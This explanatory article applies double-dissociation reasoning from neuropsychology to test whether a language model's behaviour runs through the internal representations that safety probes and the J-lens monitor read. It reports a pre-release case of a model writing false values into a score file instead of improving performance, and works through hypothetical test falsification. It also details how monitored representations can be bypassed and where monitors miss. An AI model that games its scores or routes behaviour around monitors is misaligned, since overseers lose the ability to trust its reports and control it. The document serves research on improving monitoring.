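# What dissociation evidence can show about whether a model's behaviour passes through the representations a monitor reads

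## Background on dissociations and on monitoring a model's internal states

A dissociation occurs when damage to a system impairs one ability but leaves another intact. Neuropsychologists, who study the mind through the effects of brain injury, use dissociations to work out which abilities share mechanisms. Researchers who study large language models now use the same method to study whether a model's behaviour passes through the representations that a safety monitor reads.

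These monitors read part of a model's internal state, the numbers it computes to produce each word. They raise an alarm when those numbers match a pattern associated with, for example, deception or sabotage. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a case from the audit of the model Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. As it typed the false values, an internal pattern linked to the word "manipulation" became active, which a monitor reading that pattern could have detected. But anyone relying on such a monitor needs to know whether the model could have made the same edit without the pattern becoming active. To find out, a researcher has to interfere with the pattern and see what the model then does, because observation alone cannot settle the question.

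### Single and double dissociation

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, while discussing lesions (areas of damage) in the temporal lobes of the brain. Such lesions impair the ability to tell visual patterns apart. If the same patients can still tell objects apart by touch, that is a single dissociation. Teuber thought this was weak evidence that the tissue serves vision in particular, because it might serve both senses, with vision merely the more vulnerable of the two. Better evidence would be a lesion somewhere else that impairs touch but spares vision. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, sets out Teuber's definition in terms of two patients with lesions in different places. One performs normally on Task I and poorly on Task II, and the other shows the reverse pattern.

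Teuber called this pattern "what is needed for conclusive proof". That was too strong, as the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out in 1968, because the conclusion does not follow logically. Davies treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, which a better explanation can always overturn.

Two memory patients became a standard example of dissociation. One, H.M., had severe epilepsy, and in 1953 a surgeon removed the inner part of both his temporal lobes, to 8 cm back from the tips. Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, found that his intelligence was intact, with an IQ of 112 against 104 before the operation, but that he had lost his memory for new events. He had just talked with a doctor when he entered the examining room, yet he denied that anyone had spoken to him. He could still hold a short list in mind. Milner,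 Corkin and Teuber (1968), in *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome*, found that he could repeat six digits forward and five backward, which was slightly low for his intelligence but higher than before the surgery.

K.F. showed the reverse. *The Selective Impairment of Auditory Verbal Short-Term Memory* (Warrington and Shallice, 1969) describes tests he took eleven years after fracturing the left side of his skull in a motorcycle accident. He could repeat two spoken digits at best, and only one reliably, but his long-term learning was normal. On a standard test of learning word pairs he scored 14.5, against an average of 15.7 for people in their twenties. He learned a list of ten spoken words in seven attempts, where healthy subjects needed nine on average, and two months later he still recalled seven of the ten.

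A person can fail to repeat digits because of faulty hearing or speech rather than poor memory, so Warrington and Shallice tested K.F. for both. He tapped correctly every time a target digit came up in a spoken list, which made faulty hearing an implausible cause. Pointing to the digits instead of saying them did not help him, which counted against faulty speech.

Neuropsychologists wanted to learn from such pairs which components the normal mind has and how information travels between them. The dominant theory in the 1960s held that new material reached long-term memory through short-term memory. H.M. fits that theory, since his damage could have been limited to the later stage. K.F. does not fit it, because someone whose short-term store held one or two items should have learned badly, and he did not. Davies relates that when Shallice first heard of the pattern from Warrington, he told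 her it was "theoretically impossible". The case moved opinion towards a theory with a second route into long-term memory. Some dispute remains over how far a double dissociation supports the further claim that the mind consists of separate modules.

K.F.'s half of the pair is the closer precedent for monitoring. His long-term learning continued even though his short-term store was badly damaged, and an overseer worries that dangerous behaviour could likewise bypass the monitored representation. But K.F. did much better with printed digits than with spoken ones, repeating 19 of 20 printed pairs correctly against 12 of 20 spoken pairs, and Warrington and Shallice suggested that he might have been using a separate short-term store for visual material. His results are therefore evidence that learning can bypass the short-term store for spoken material, but not that it can happen without any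 short-term storage.

Studies of models use interventions instead of patients. A single dissociation occurs when an intervention impairs task A but not task B. A double dissociation needs two interventions, one that impairs A more than B and another that impairs B more than A.

### What a monitor reads inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers known as the residual stream. The model is a stack of layers, and each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) likens the residual stream to a shared memory. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. After the last layer, a fixed matrix uses the vector to compute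 a score for every possible next token. The vector's values across the layers are the model's activations.

Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. If a direction represents "French", the activation's component along it measures how strongly that concept is present at that point in the text. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) calls the general claim by its usual name, the linear representation hypothesis, and states it in terms of linear subspaces, of which a single direction is the simplest case. The hypothesis has some experimental support, but it does not guarantee that a particular concept has exactly one direction. A model could store the same information twice.

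A probe is a simple classifier that finds such a direction from examples. To build one for deception, a researcher runs the model on texts labelled honest or deceptive, records the activations at a chosen layer, and fits a weight vector w that separates the two groups. For a new activation h, the probe's score is the dot product w · h, plus a constant. Training the probe does not change the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the spread of the technique to researchers in the 2010s who tested whether they could extract syntactic categories or sentence length from a layer's activations.

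A monitor adds a threshold and an alarm to a probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes went from a diagnostic tool to an active safety measure in this way. Much of the appeal is that a probe takes little extra compute, since it reuses numbers the model has already computed, while a text classifier has to run a second language model over the output. Some monitors read a set of directions. Anthropic's, for example, reads the J-space, in which each direction corresponds to a word the model is disposed to say. A monitor's monitored representation is the part of the model's internal state that it reads.

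### Lesions and swaps

Two kinds of intervention test whether a representation matters to behaviour. A lesion removes it. Machine-learning researchers call this ablation, and for a single direction v of length one the arithmetic is short:

h′ = h − (v · h) v

If the activation's component along v was 3, it is now 0, and everything at right angles to v is unchanged. The later layers then run on h′. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) lists other ways to lesion a component: setting its activations to zero, setting them to their average over many inputs, adding random noise to them, and replacing them with values from a different input.

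In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to answer factual true-or-false questions incorrectly. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary, each with its own direction. They subtracted the contributions of 16 features linked to truth from the activation just before the answer. Across 800 statements, this changed 90 answers, 86 from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way. Random damage would be unlikely to push so consistently in one direction. The subtraction removed evidence for answering "True", but it did not make the model honest, since its accuracy did not rise.

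A swap replaces one represented value with another and leaves the rest of the activation alone. Anthropic asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. Just before the answer, the pattern for "soccer" was the strongest in the J-space, and Claude said "soccer". The pattern might have correlated with the answer without affecting it, so the researchers removed the "soccer" pattern and added an equally strong "rugby" pattern. Claude then said it had been thinking of rugby, which shows that the pattern did affect the answer.

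A successful swap is hard to attribute to general disruption, because it produces the specific new answer that was predicted. A lesion is weaker evidence in this respect, because the prediction is only that performance will get worse, and many kinds of damage would do that. But a lesion shows what the model can still do without the representation, which is what an overseer wants to know.

### Readable, used, and used exclusively

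Reports on monitoring often conflate three findings that each need their own evidence: that a concept can be read from the activations, that a behaviour depends on the representation of that concept, and that the behaviour depends on nothing else.

A property is readable if a probe can predict it on new examples. However, a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label, so researchers also train probes on randomly assigned labels to see how much of the score memorisation could explain. An accurate probe may also be detecting something other than the intended property. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work in which a detector with an AUC of 0.998, where 1 means perfect separation of the two classes, had not necessarily identified malicious content.

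Showing that a model's behaviour depends on a representation requires an intervention, since the model may not use a representation that a probe reads accurately and may use one that a probe reads poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects in an image. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the representation that covered the objects, but overwriting those parts had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, overwriting them changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. Someone who picks the layer with the best probe accuracy may therefore monitor a copy that the model no longer uses. Monitoring that copy can still be useful while it matches the representation that causes the behaviour, but nothing ensures that it will keep matching.

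Tiwari and colleagues ranked an autoencoder's features twice, by how closely each lined up with a truth probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features that were on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 percent of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The probe-only features changed the probe's reading far more than the shared ones did. When the team ranked features on half the data and tested on the other half, the difference shrank, with 12 percent of answers flipped for shared features and 8.5 percent for probe-only features. The probe-only features therefore also affected the model's answers, but less than the shared ones did.

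An overseer relying on a monitor most needs to know that the information driving the dangerous behaviour can reach the output only through the monitored representation. The behaviour will still depend on other parts of the network, because writing any sentence uses much of it. Showing that the behaviour depends on the representation does not establish that the information has no other route. Even the most effective lesion in the Gemma experiment left at least 73 percent of answers unchanged. In those cases, either the model drew on other information or enough of the removed kind remained, and the flip rate alone cannot distinguish between the two. Similarly, the rugby swap shows that Claude's report came from the edited pattern on that occasion, but not whether Claude could use its choice of sport for other things through a different path.

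### How a model differs from a patient

Neuropsychologists have to work with whatever lesions accident, disease and surgery cause. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that unobserved confounding factors can influence the results of brain studies, and both memory patients illustrate the problem. Warrington and Shallice met K.F. long after his injury and compared him with healthy people rather than with his earlier self. H.M. had test scores from before his operation, but the operation also reduced his seizures, which may be why his IQ went up. Comparing his scores before and after therefore mixes the effect of the lesion with the effect of having fewer seizures. His lesion was also incomplete, and Milner and colleagues thought this might explain the slight learning he still showed on some tasks.

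A researcher with access to a model's activations can run the same prompt with and without a lesion and change nothing else. The researcher can then remove the lesion, restore it, or replace it with a different one in the same model. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) similarly treats the absence of parts from a model's design as a controlled lesion, with the advantage that the removal is "exact, verifiable, and reproducible".

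This control removes the need for some assumptions that neuropsychology depends on. One is universality, the assumption that all healthy minds share one basic structure. Neuropsychologists need it to treat H.M. and K.F. as evidence about the same system. With a model, both halves of a double dissociation can come from one network. Another is subtractivity, the assumption that damage removes components and does not add new ones. Patients spend years learning to work around an injury, and these workarounds can hide what the injury took away, even if they involve no new components. A model with frozen weights learns nothing between the lesion and the test, though other components may still partly compensate within a single run.

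In a model, a lesion can remove a direction exactly, but the concept may survive elsewhere in the activation. A lesion can also put the model in a state that did not occur in training, so *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) treats lesion results as a controlled stress test rather than a description of what the component normally does. Small interventions reduce this risk. In the Gemma experiment, the removed features made up 5.7 percent of the activation's length on average, and the model still gave well-formed answers.

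Universality also let a finding from one patient count as evidence about everyone. Language models may differ in architecture, training data and how they represent a given concept, so a lesion result for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct may not hold for other models. Further training can also change where the information travels within a model, so an overseer has to repeat the test whenever the developer updates it.

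## What it means for a behaviour to bypass a monitored representation

A bypass is a causal path from input to behaviour that does not run through the monitored representation. It does not imply that the model is hiding anything. It also differs from an alarm threshold that is too high or a probe that learned the wrong pattern, either of which an overseer might mean when worrying that a model "can deceive without the monitor noticing".

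To test for a bypass, a researcher needs three variables. X is a feature of the input that the researcher can switch on and off, such as a sentence telling the model that nobody will check its work. M is the monitored representation. Y is the behaviour, such as falsifying a test result. In a causal graph, the monitored route has an arrow from X to M and another from M to Y. A third arrow, from X to Y, represents every path through the network that avoids M. Such a path counts as "direct" even if it passes through dozens of layers.

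Neuropsychologists draw similar graphs. Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, discusses one with two routes from hearing a word to saying it, one through a "semantic system" and one around it. A person with damage to the semantic route could therefore repeat a word without understanding it. Glymour leaves out such alternative pathways when he asks which graphs patient data can distinguish, because they would make a hard problem harder. Even without them, some different graphs predict exactly the same set of patients. With a model, a researcher can set M to a chosen value and measure how much of X's effect on Y remains.

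### Total, direct and indirect effects

Statisticians call this causal mediation analysis and call M a mediator. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains it with a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on the disease. To measure the drug's effect apart from the aspirin's, one would give each patient the drug but keep their aspirin at the amount they would have taken without the drug.

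For a model, let x mean that the trigger is in the prompt and x* that it is not. M(x) is the value M takes when the trigger is present, and Y(x, m) is the average rate of the behaviour when the trigger is present and M is held at m. Pearl's definitions then become:

Total effect = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*))

Direct effect = Y(x, M(x*)) − Y(x*, M(x*))

Indirect effect = Y(x*, M(x)) − Y(x*, M(x*))

The natural direct effect is how much the trigger changes the behaviour while M stays at its no-trigger value. The natural indirect effect is how much the behaviour changes when M takes its trigger value in a prompt without the trigger.

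Pearl contrasts the natural direct effect with the controlled direct effect, for which the researcher holds M at the same fixed value in every case. The two can differ, for example when a patient takes aspirin only if treated and the treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero, because it is measured at the patient's untreated aspirin level, which is zero, and the treatment does nothing without aspirin. If a doctor fixed the aspirin at a normal dose, the treatment would work, so the controlled direct effect at that dose is not zero.

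A lesion that sets M to zero in every run measures a controlled effect. Clamping M, or holding it at the value it had in the undisturbed no-trigger run, measures the natural effect. Clamping is usually the better test of a monitor because it recreates the case an overseer fears, in which the trigger is present but M looks the same as it would without the trigger.

Researchers can measure a natural direct effect in a model by rerunning it, but doctors rarely can in a patient, because it requires the same patient both with and without the treatment. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used this approach to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to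 13.1, and this change was the total effect.

In a related test, they changed "she" to "he" in sentences about two people with different jobs, and treated the model's attention heads, which move information between token positions, as M. In all but the smallest version of GPT-2, the indirect effect through the heads was larger than the direct effect. In one version with 144 heads, 10 were enough to match the indirect effect of all 144.

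### A worked example

Suppose a model falsifies test results in 60 percent of runs with the trigger and 10 percent of runs without it. The total effect is 50 percentage points. A researcher repeats the trigger runs with M clamped to its no-trigger value, and the model falsifies results in 45 percent of them. The direct effect is 45 − 10 = 35 points, so 70 percent of the trigger's effect (35/50) bypasses M in this setting.

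M can be active in a run even if the behaviour in that run does not depend on it, so a monitor would not necessarily miss 70 percent of falsifications. Measuring the monitor's coverage requires a separate calculation.

The indirect effect may differ from the other 15 points, because Pearl shows that direct and indirect effects are guaranteed to add up to the total only in linear systems, and a language model is not linear. Measuring the indirect effect takes a fourth set of runs, without the trigger but with M set to its trigger value. If the model falsifies results in 25 percent of those runs, M can add 15 points by itself, and the two effects add up to 50. If the rate stays at 10 percent, the indirect effect is zero even though clamping M removed 15 points, so M matters only in combination with something else that the trigger changes. The direct effect is 35 points in both cases. Vig and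 colleagues were surprised to find that the two effects roughly added up to the total for GPT-2's attention heads.

The names also vary between papers. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) uses "natural indirect effect" for the behaviour lost when M alone takes its value from the alternative prompt, which is the 15 points here if the trigger prompt is the starting point. It uses "pure indirect effect" for the behaviour that comes back when M alone is restored, which corresponds to the indirect effect in the formulas above. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking which runs each paper compared.

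Percentages can mislead when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. In Pearl's example, a contraceptive pill is suspected of causing blood clots, but it also protects against them indirectly by preventing pregnancy, which causes clots. M could likewise reduce a behaviour, for instance if it represents the thought that falsifying results is wrong. If clamping M raised the rate from 60 to 70 percent, the direct effect would be 60 points, or 120 percent of the 50-point total effect. Reporting the effect in points as well as the share is clearer.

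The shares of an effect attributed to different routes can also fail to add up. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions that it could decline to answer, and added a direction associated with high or low confidence to its activations. The model declined 66.5 percent of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0 percent under the strongest push towards high confidence. Their analysis attributed 67.1 percent of the effect to a shift in the model's confidence in its options and 26.2 percent to a change in how confidence translated into declining. Those shares would leave about 7 percent for other routes, but the team estimated a direct effect of −0.32 out of a total of −0.82, or 39 percent. The figures conflict because the team measured effects in log-odds,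 where direct and indirect effects need not sum to the total. The team also inferred the routes by regression on the model's output probabilities, without holding confidence fixed inside the model, so the result rests on assumptions about confounding that a clamp largely avoids.

### Full mediation, partial bypass and complete bypass

Full mediation means that the trigger affects the behaviour only through M. In the worked example, it predicts that clamping M will bring the rate down to 10 percent, and a rate reliably above that would refute it. Complete bypass means that M carries none of the effect, so the rate should stay at 60 percent under the clamp. A reliable change from 60 percent would refute complete bypass, provided that an equally large change to an unrelated direction does not have the same result. Partial bypass predicts a rate between the two, and a result at either end would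 refute it. With enough runs, the observed 45 percent rules out both full mediation and complete bypass.

No number of runs can show that a bypass is exactly zero. A researcher who wants to claim full mediation should decide beforehand how large a bypass they would tolerate, say 3 percentage points, and do enough runs to rule out anything larger. An average close to 10 percent can also hide a few prompts on which the model falsifies results every time despite the clamp. An overseer would want to know about those prompts, so the results for individual prompts matter too.

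*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a clamp test of this kind. The researchers used prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which require the model to work out "spider" without saying it. They built a representation of the unspoken concept, split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside, and swapped only the outside part for another concept's. Across 90 prompts, this changed the answer to fit the new concept 28 percent of the time. When they also clamped the original concept's J-space coordinates to their undisturbed values, the figure fell to 6 percent.

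Most of the effect of the outside part therefore depended on the new concept returning to the J-space at a later layer. The remaining 6 percent may be a real bypass, or it may have travelled through the unclamped coordinates of related words. When the task was to name a concept the model had silently chosen, the equivalent swap worked 5 percent of the time without the clamp and never with it. That is what we would expect under full mediation, although the swap had little effect even without the clamp.

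A behaviour that survives the clamp may still pass through M in ordinary use. *Slaying the Hydra* compares the problem to two people throwing rocks at a bottle, where the second rock would have broken the bottle if the first had never been thrown. In GPT-2, some attention heads became active only after researchers ablated the heads that normally performed the task. A high rate under the clamp shows that the model can produce the behaviour without M's usual signal, but it may do so through a redundant route that was idle until the researcher intervened.

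A failed measurement can also look like complete bypass. *Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) measured whether models' answers depend on the reasoning they write beforehand. The study replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a run without reasoning, and recorded how far the log-probability of the reference answer fell. As a control, it did the same at an equal number of other tokens. The mediation index is the difference between the two falls divided by their sum, and the bypass score is 1 minus the index. If the falls are 3 and 1, for example, both scores are 0.5.

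When both falls are tiny, the index would mostly reflect noise, so the team sets it to 0. The bypass score is then 1, the same as for a model whose behaviour doesn't depend on its reasoning. Researchers who use such a score should report the two falls alongside it and treat cases where neither replacement had an effect as uninformative.

### Readable or not, used or not

Clamping M shows whether the behaviour uses it, but not whether a monitor can read it. A monitor combines a place in the model, M, with a tool for reading what is there, and either can be the wrong choice. There are four possible combinations:

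| | The behaviour uses M | The behaviour does not use M |
|---|---|---|
| The tool can read the concept in M | The monitor reads a cause of the behaviour | The monitor reads a by-product, which may still give a warning |
| The tool cannot read the concept in M | The tool misses information that is there | The monitor has to look elsewhere |

*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found two readable representations in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, one that the model's output used and one that it bypassed. The bypassed representation tracked the output's entropy, meaning how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The researchers pushed this representation through a range of 0.93 nats, a unit of entropy, but the actual entropy moved by only 0.04 nats on chat text and 0.06 on web text. If the representation set the output's entropy, the entropy should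 have moved by about the full 0.93. Pushing a separate representation of surprise did move the output's entropy by roughly the full amount. A representation is used or bypassed only with respect to a particular behaviour, so the entropy representation may still affect something else.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reviews methods that erase a concept until a probe can no longer recover it. In one of these methods, amnesic probing, the result is the change in behaviour rather than the drop in the probe's accuracy.

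A monitor that reads M can raise an alarm even when the behaviour does not use M, as long as the trigger that causes the behaviour also activates M. If M were active in 95 percent of the trigger runs in the worked example, the alarm would go off in most of the runs where the falsification bypassed M. In a similar case from the J-space experiments, the name of a passage's language appeared in the J-space during tasks where swapping it had no effect on what the model did.

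But a different prompt or further training might separate the behaviour from such a by-product. By contrast, when M fully mediates the effect, anything that returns M to its innocent value also removes the effect.

If a behaviour uses M but the tool cannot read the concept there, the problem is usually with the tool. Suppose swapping one value of M for another changes the behaviour in the predicted way. The later layers must then be getting the relevant information from M, so a probe that finds nothing there is missing it. The probe may be too simple for the way the model encodes the concept, or its training examples may have been poor. Before concluding this, the researcher should check that the swap did not insert something M never normally contains, because in that case the behaviour may not use M in ordinary runs.

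Anthropic reads the J-space with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which scores how strongly an activation disposes the model, on average, to say each vocabulary token now or later. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. The researchers found that swapping number words worked poorly, and that these words were only weakly present in the lens before the swap. They suggest that the model may do arithmetic on small numbers outside the J-space, which would be a bypass, or that it may represent those numbers in directions that don't line up with the lens's directions for number tokens, which would be a fault in the lens. An overseer would respond to a bypass by monitoring another part of the model, and to a faulty lens by building a better one.

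*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and Liu, 2026) gives a further reason to expect blind spots. It shows mathematically that the lens favours "coherent" features, which are roughly directions along which a small push grows consistently as it passes through the model. The lens averages over many contexts, so a feature that pushes the output in opposite directions in different contexts could partly cancel out in the average, even if it strongly affects behaviour in each of them. The paper checks its theory on a toy transformer, not on a large language model.

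When a concept is neither readable nor used in M, the monitor gives no warning. In the J-space experiments, for example, the model wrapped lines at about the right width without any character count appearing in the J-space.

### What to fix before the test

The size of a bypass depends on the choice of behaviour, inputs, layers, token positions and the directions that count as M. Researchers need to settle all of these in advance so that they can't adjust them after seeing the results.

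The researcher needs a scoring rule and a scale for the behaviour. "Falsifies a result" might cover only editing a number, or also leaving a failed test out of the report. A clamp may lower the probability of an answer without changing which answer is most likely, so the same runs can show a large effect when the scale is probability and none when it is the model's top answer.

The prompts should come in pairs that differ only in the trigger. Both prompts in a pair should have the same number of tokens, or the researcher needs a rule for matching positions, because a clamp copies values from one run to the other. The choice of prompts can greatly change the result. In GPT-2 small, Vig and colleagues found a total effect of 129 for professions stereotyped as female and 15 for those stereotyped as male.

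Layers and token positions have to be chosen together, because a transformer moves information between positions from layer to layer. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a model may read its written reasoning in an early layer and carry the result forward at other positions. Replacing the reasoning tokens' activations in a later layer would then leave the answer unchanged, even though the answer had depended on the reasoning. In DialoGPT-large, a 36-layer model, the mediation index was above zero only in the first three layers, so a test at layer 20 would have scored the model as bypassing its reasoning completely.

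Clamping a single layer has the opposite problem, since later layers can recompute the concept and write it back into M. The clamp should therefore cover every layer the monitor reads. For the J-space, this could be the band from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the model, where the researchers found that the J-space carries meaningful content.

The choice of directions alone can decide the result. When Vig and colleagues took every neuron at the profession word as M, the direct effect was zero by definition, because setting all those neurons to their original values has the same effect as restoring the original word. Testing components one at a time can instead understate the indirect effect. In GPT-2 small, the indirect effects of the individual neurons added up to 4.0, while changing all of them together gave an indirect effect of 112.3.

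The J-space raises the same issue. There are more J-lens directions than dimensions in the residual stream, so if any number of them could be combined, they might account for every activation, and nothing could bypass them. The researchers therefore count only combinations of a few directions, usually no more than 25, a limit they call "somewhat arbitrary". With this limit, the J-space accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in the activations. M should contain exactly what the deployed monitor reads, because a higher limit would make bypasses look smaller without improving a monitor that reads only the strongest few directions.

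With these choices, we might state the claim in the worked example as follows: "We test this version of the model on 400 pairs of prompts that differ only in the sentence about checking. If we clamp the probe's direction to its no-trigger value at every prompt token in layers 20 to 40, the model will edit a test result in no more than 13 percent of trigger runs." A rate of 45 percent would refute this claim.

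## Testing a route by swapping one concept for another

A swap tests whether a behaviour changes to match when the monitored representation, M, is given a new value, whereas a clamp tests whether the behaviour survives while M stays fixed. In a swap, the researcher changes only M and keeps the prompt the same, so the result measures what Pearl calls an indirect effect.

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic ran many such swaps for *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used the J-lens to decide which direction in the residual stream stands for which word.

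### How the J-lens finds a word's direction

Suppose a researcher changes the residual stream at one token position, partway through the model. The later layers carry the change forward to the final-layer vectors at that position and every later one. If the change is small enough, the shift in each final vector is roughly proportional to it. The Jacobian is a matrix whose entries give how far each number in the final vector moves per unit of change in each number of the earlier vector.

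The Jacobian differs from prompt to prompt, because a model puts the same concept to different uses in different contexts. Gurnee and colleagues wanted only the model's general tendency to say a word, so they took an average:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final-layer vector at position t′. The average runs over 1,000 text samples, every position t, and every position t′ from t onwards. It includes later positions because a model may represent a concept at one position and output the word for it several tokens later.

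The lens uses this average as a shortcut past all the remaining layers:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Multiplying h by J_ℓ estimates the final-layer vector that h tends to lead to. Then "norm" rescales that vector as the model normally would, the fixed matrix W_U turns it into a score for each vocabulary token, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, this procedure would be the logit lens, an older method that reads a middle layer as if it were the last one.

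Each word w also has its own direction, v_w = J_ℓᵀ u_w, where u_w is the vector the model uses to score that word at the output. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes v_w as the steepest first-order steering direction, meaning that among all small changes of the same length, one along v_w raises the word's average score the most. This makes v_w a natural direction to edit as well as to read.

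The J-space contains only nonnegative combinations of a few such directions. A swap normally edits two directions and leaves the rest unchanged, including those for closely related words.

### The arithmetic of a swap

To exchange a source concept s and a target concept t, the researchers compute

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V†h

V is a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors v_s and v_t. Multiplying h by V†, the pseudoinverse of V, gives two coordinates, which are the amounts of v_s and v_t that together come closest to h. The function σ swaps the two coordinates. The formula then adds to h the change that gives it the swapped coordinates.

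For example, suppose a residual stream has three dimensions (real models have thousands). The vector v_s = (1, 0, 0) stands for "spider", v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) stands for "ant", and the activation is h = (3.3, 0.4, 5).

1. The coordinates are c = (3, 0.5), because 3v_s + 0.5v_t = (3.3, 0.4, 0). The dot products of h with the two vectors are 3.3 and 2.3, which would overstate "ant" because the vectors overlap.
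2. Exchanging the coordinates gives σ(c) = (0.5, 3), so σ(c) − c = (−2.5, 2.5).
3. The change to the activation is −2.5v_s + 2.5v_t = (−1, 2, 0).
4. The new activation is h′ = (2.3, 2.4, 5).

The activation now contains as much "ant" as it used to contain "spider". The third number, which represents everything else in the activation, is still 5.

With two vectors, the formula simplifies to

h′ = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

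The size of the edit therefore depends on the gap between the two coordinates. If they were 0.03 and 0.01 instead of 3 and 0.5, the edit would be 125 times smaller. The model would then probably not change its answer, even if it was using the concept "spider" in a form that these two vectors do not capture.

Researchers can also apply the swap at double strength, which makes the change twice as large. In the example, the coordinates would become −2 for "spider" and 5.5 for "ant". The model may never reach a negative amount of "spider" by itself, so success at double strength is weaker evidence about what happens in ordinary runs.

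### Swaps that redirected the answer

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. When they swapped the concept "spider" for "ant" at every token, Claude's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

Swaps also changed plans and decisions. Claude completed a rhyming couplet with "the coming fight", and "fight" was already active at the start of the line. Swapping it for "light" produced "the morning light", so the planned rhyme had affected the word before it. In another test, Claude was given a description of past choices between A and B, was told that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and had to decide whether to repeat its last choice. Words for the appropriate strategy, such as "repeat" or "switch", were active at the end of the prompt. Swapping the two strategies reversed the choice in both directions.

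The team then tested 50 factual prompts that required one unspoken intermediate step, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top answer in 54 percent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

As with the rugby swap, such specific new answers are hard to attribute to general damage. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) measured how often random damage produces such answers in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model from Google. They swapped one country for another, or one product for another, and checked whether the model gave the new country's capital or the new product's maker. Random edits of the same size produced the new answer at most 1 percent of the time.

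But the vector for the intermediate concept might contain some of the answer. If the "spider" vector overlapped with the vector for "8", and "ant" with "6", the swap could change the answer directly, even if the model never used the animal concept. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate concepts with swapping the answers at different depths. If the intermediate swap worked only through an overlap with the answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 percent.

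Arithmetic gave a more direct check. To solve (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Sonnet 4.5 has to compute 21 and then 42. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model favour 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 raised the probability of 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The researchers inserted the same number both times, so the difference must come from what the model did with it afterwards.

They also tested whether the same swap could change the answers to many questions. Replacing "France" with "China" made the model give China's capital, language and continent when the prompt asked for France's. A vector that contained only "Beijing" could not have produced all three answers. The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions per category and twelve pairs of items per question. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength.

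The success rate varied widely between categories. At normal strength, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and number swaps in none of 48. Month swaps sometimes succeeded, and animal swaps rarely did. Swaps tended to fail when the source word's vector was only weakly present in the activation before the swap, as the formula predicts. When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the original answer and ranked the new one below it.

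### Replication on open models

Anthropic invited Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, to review the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) accepts that models keep some intermediate results in a kind of working memory, and that the J-lens gives useful but imperfect access to it. Nanda found the swaps of unspoken concepts especially convincing and could think of no good alternative explanation for the repeat-or-switch result. Nanda expects the J-lens to help auditors more with forming hypotheses about a model's behaviour than with confirming them, and to produce many false positives.

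Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia also tried to replicate the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. They built a lens from 25 text samples. Swapping the item the model was about to report had a weak effect in the expected direction. Reading and swapping both worked on multilingual prompts, but the tests with poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks these failures could be due to experimenter error or to Qwen being a weaker model.

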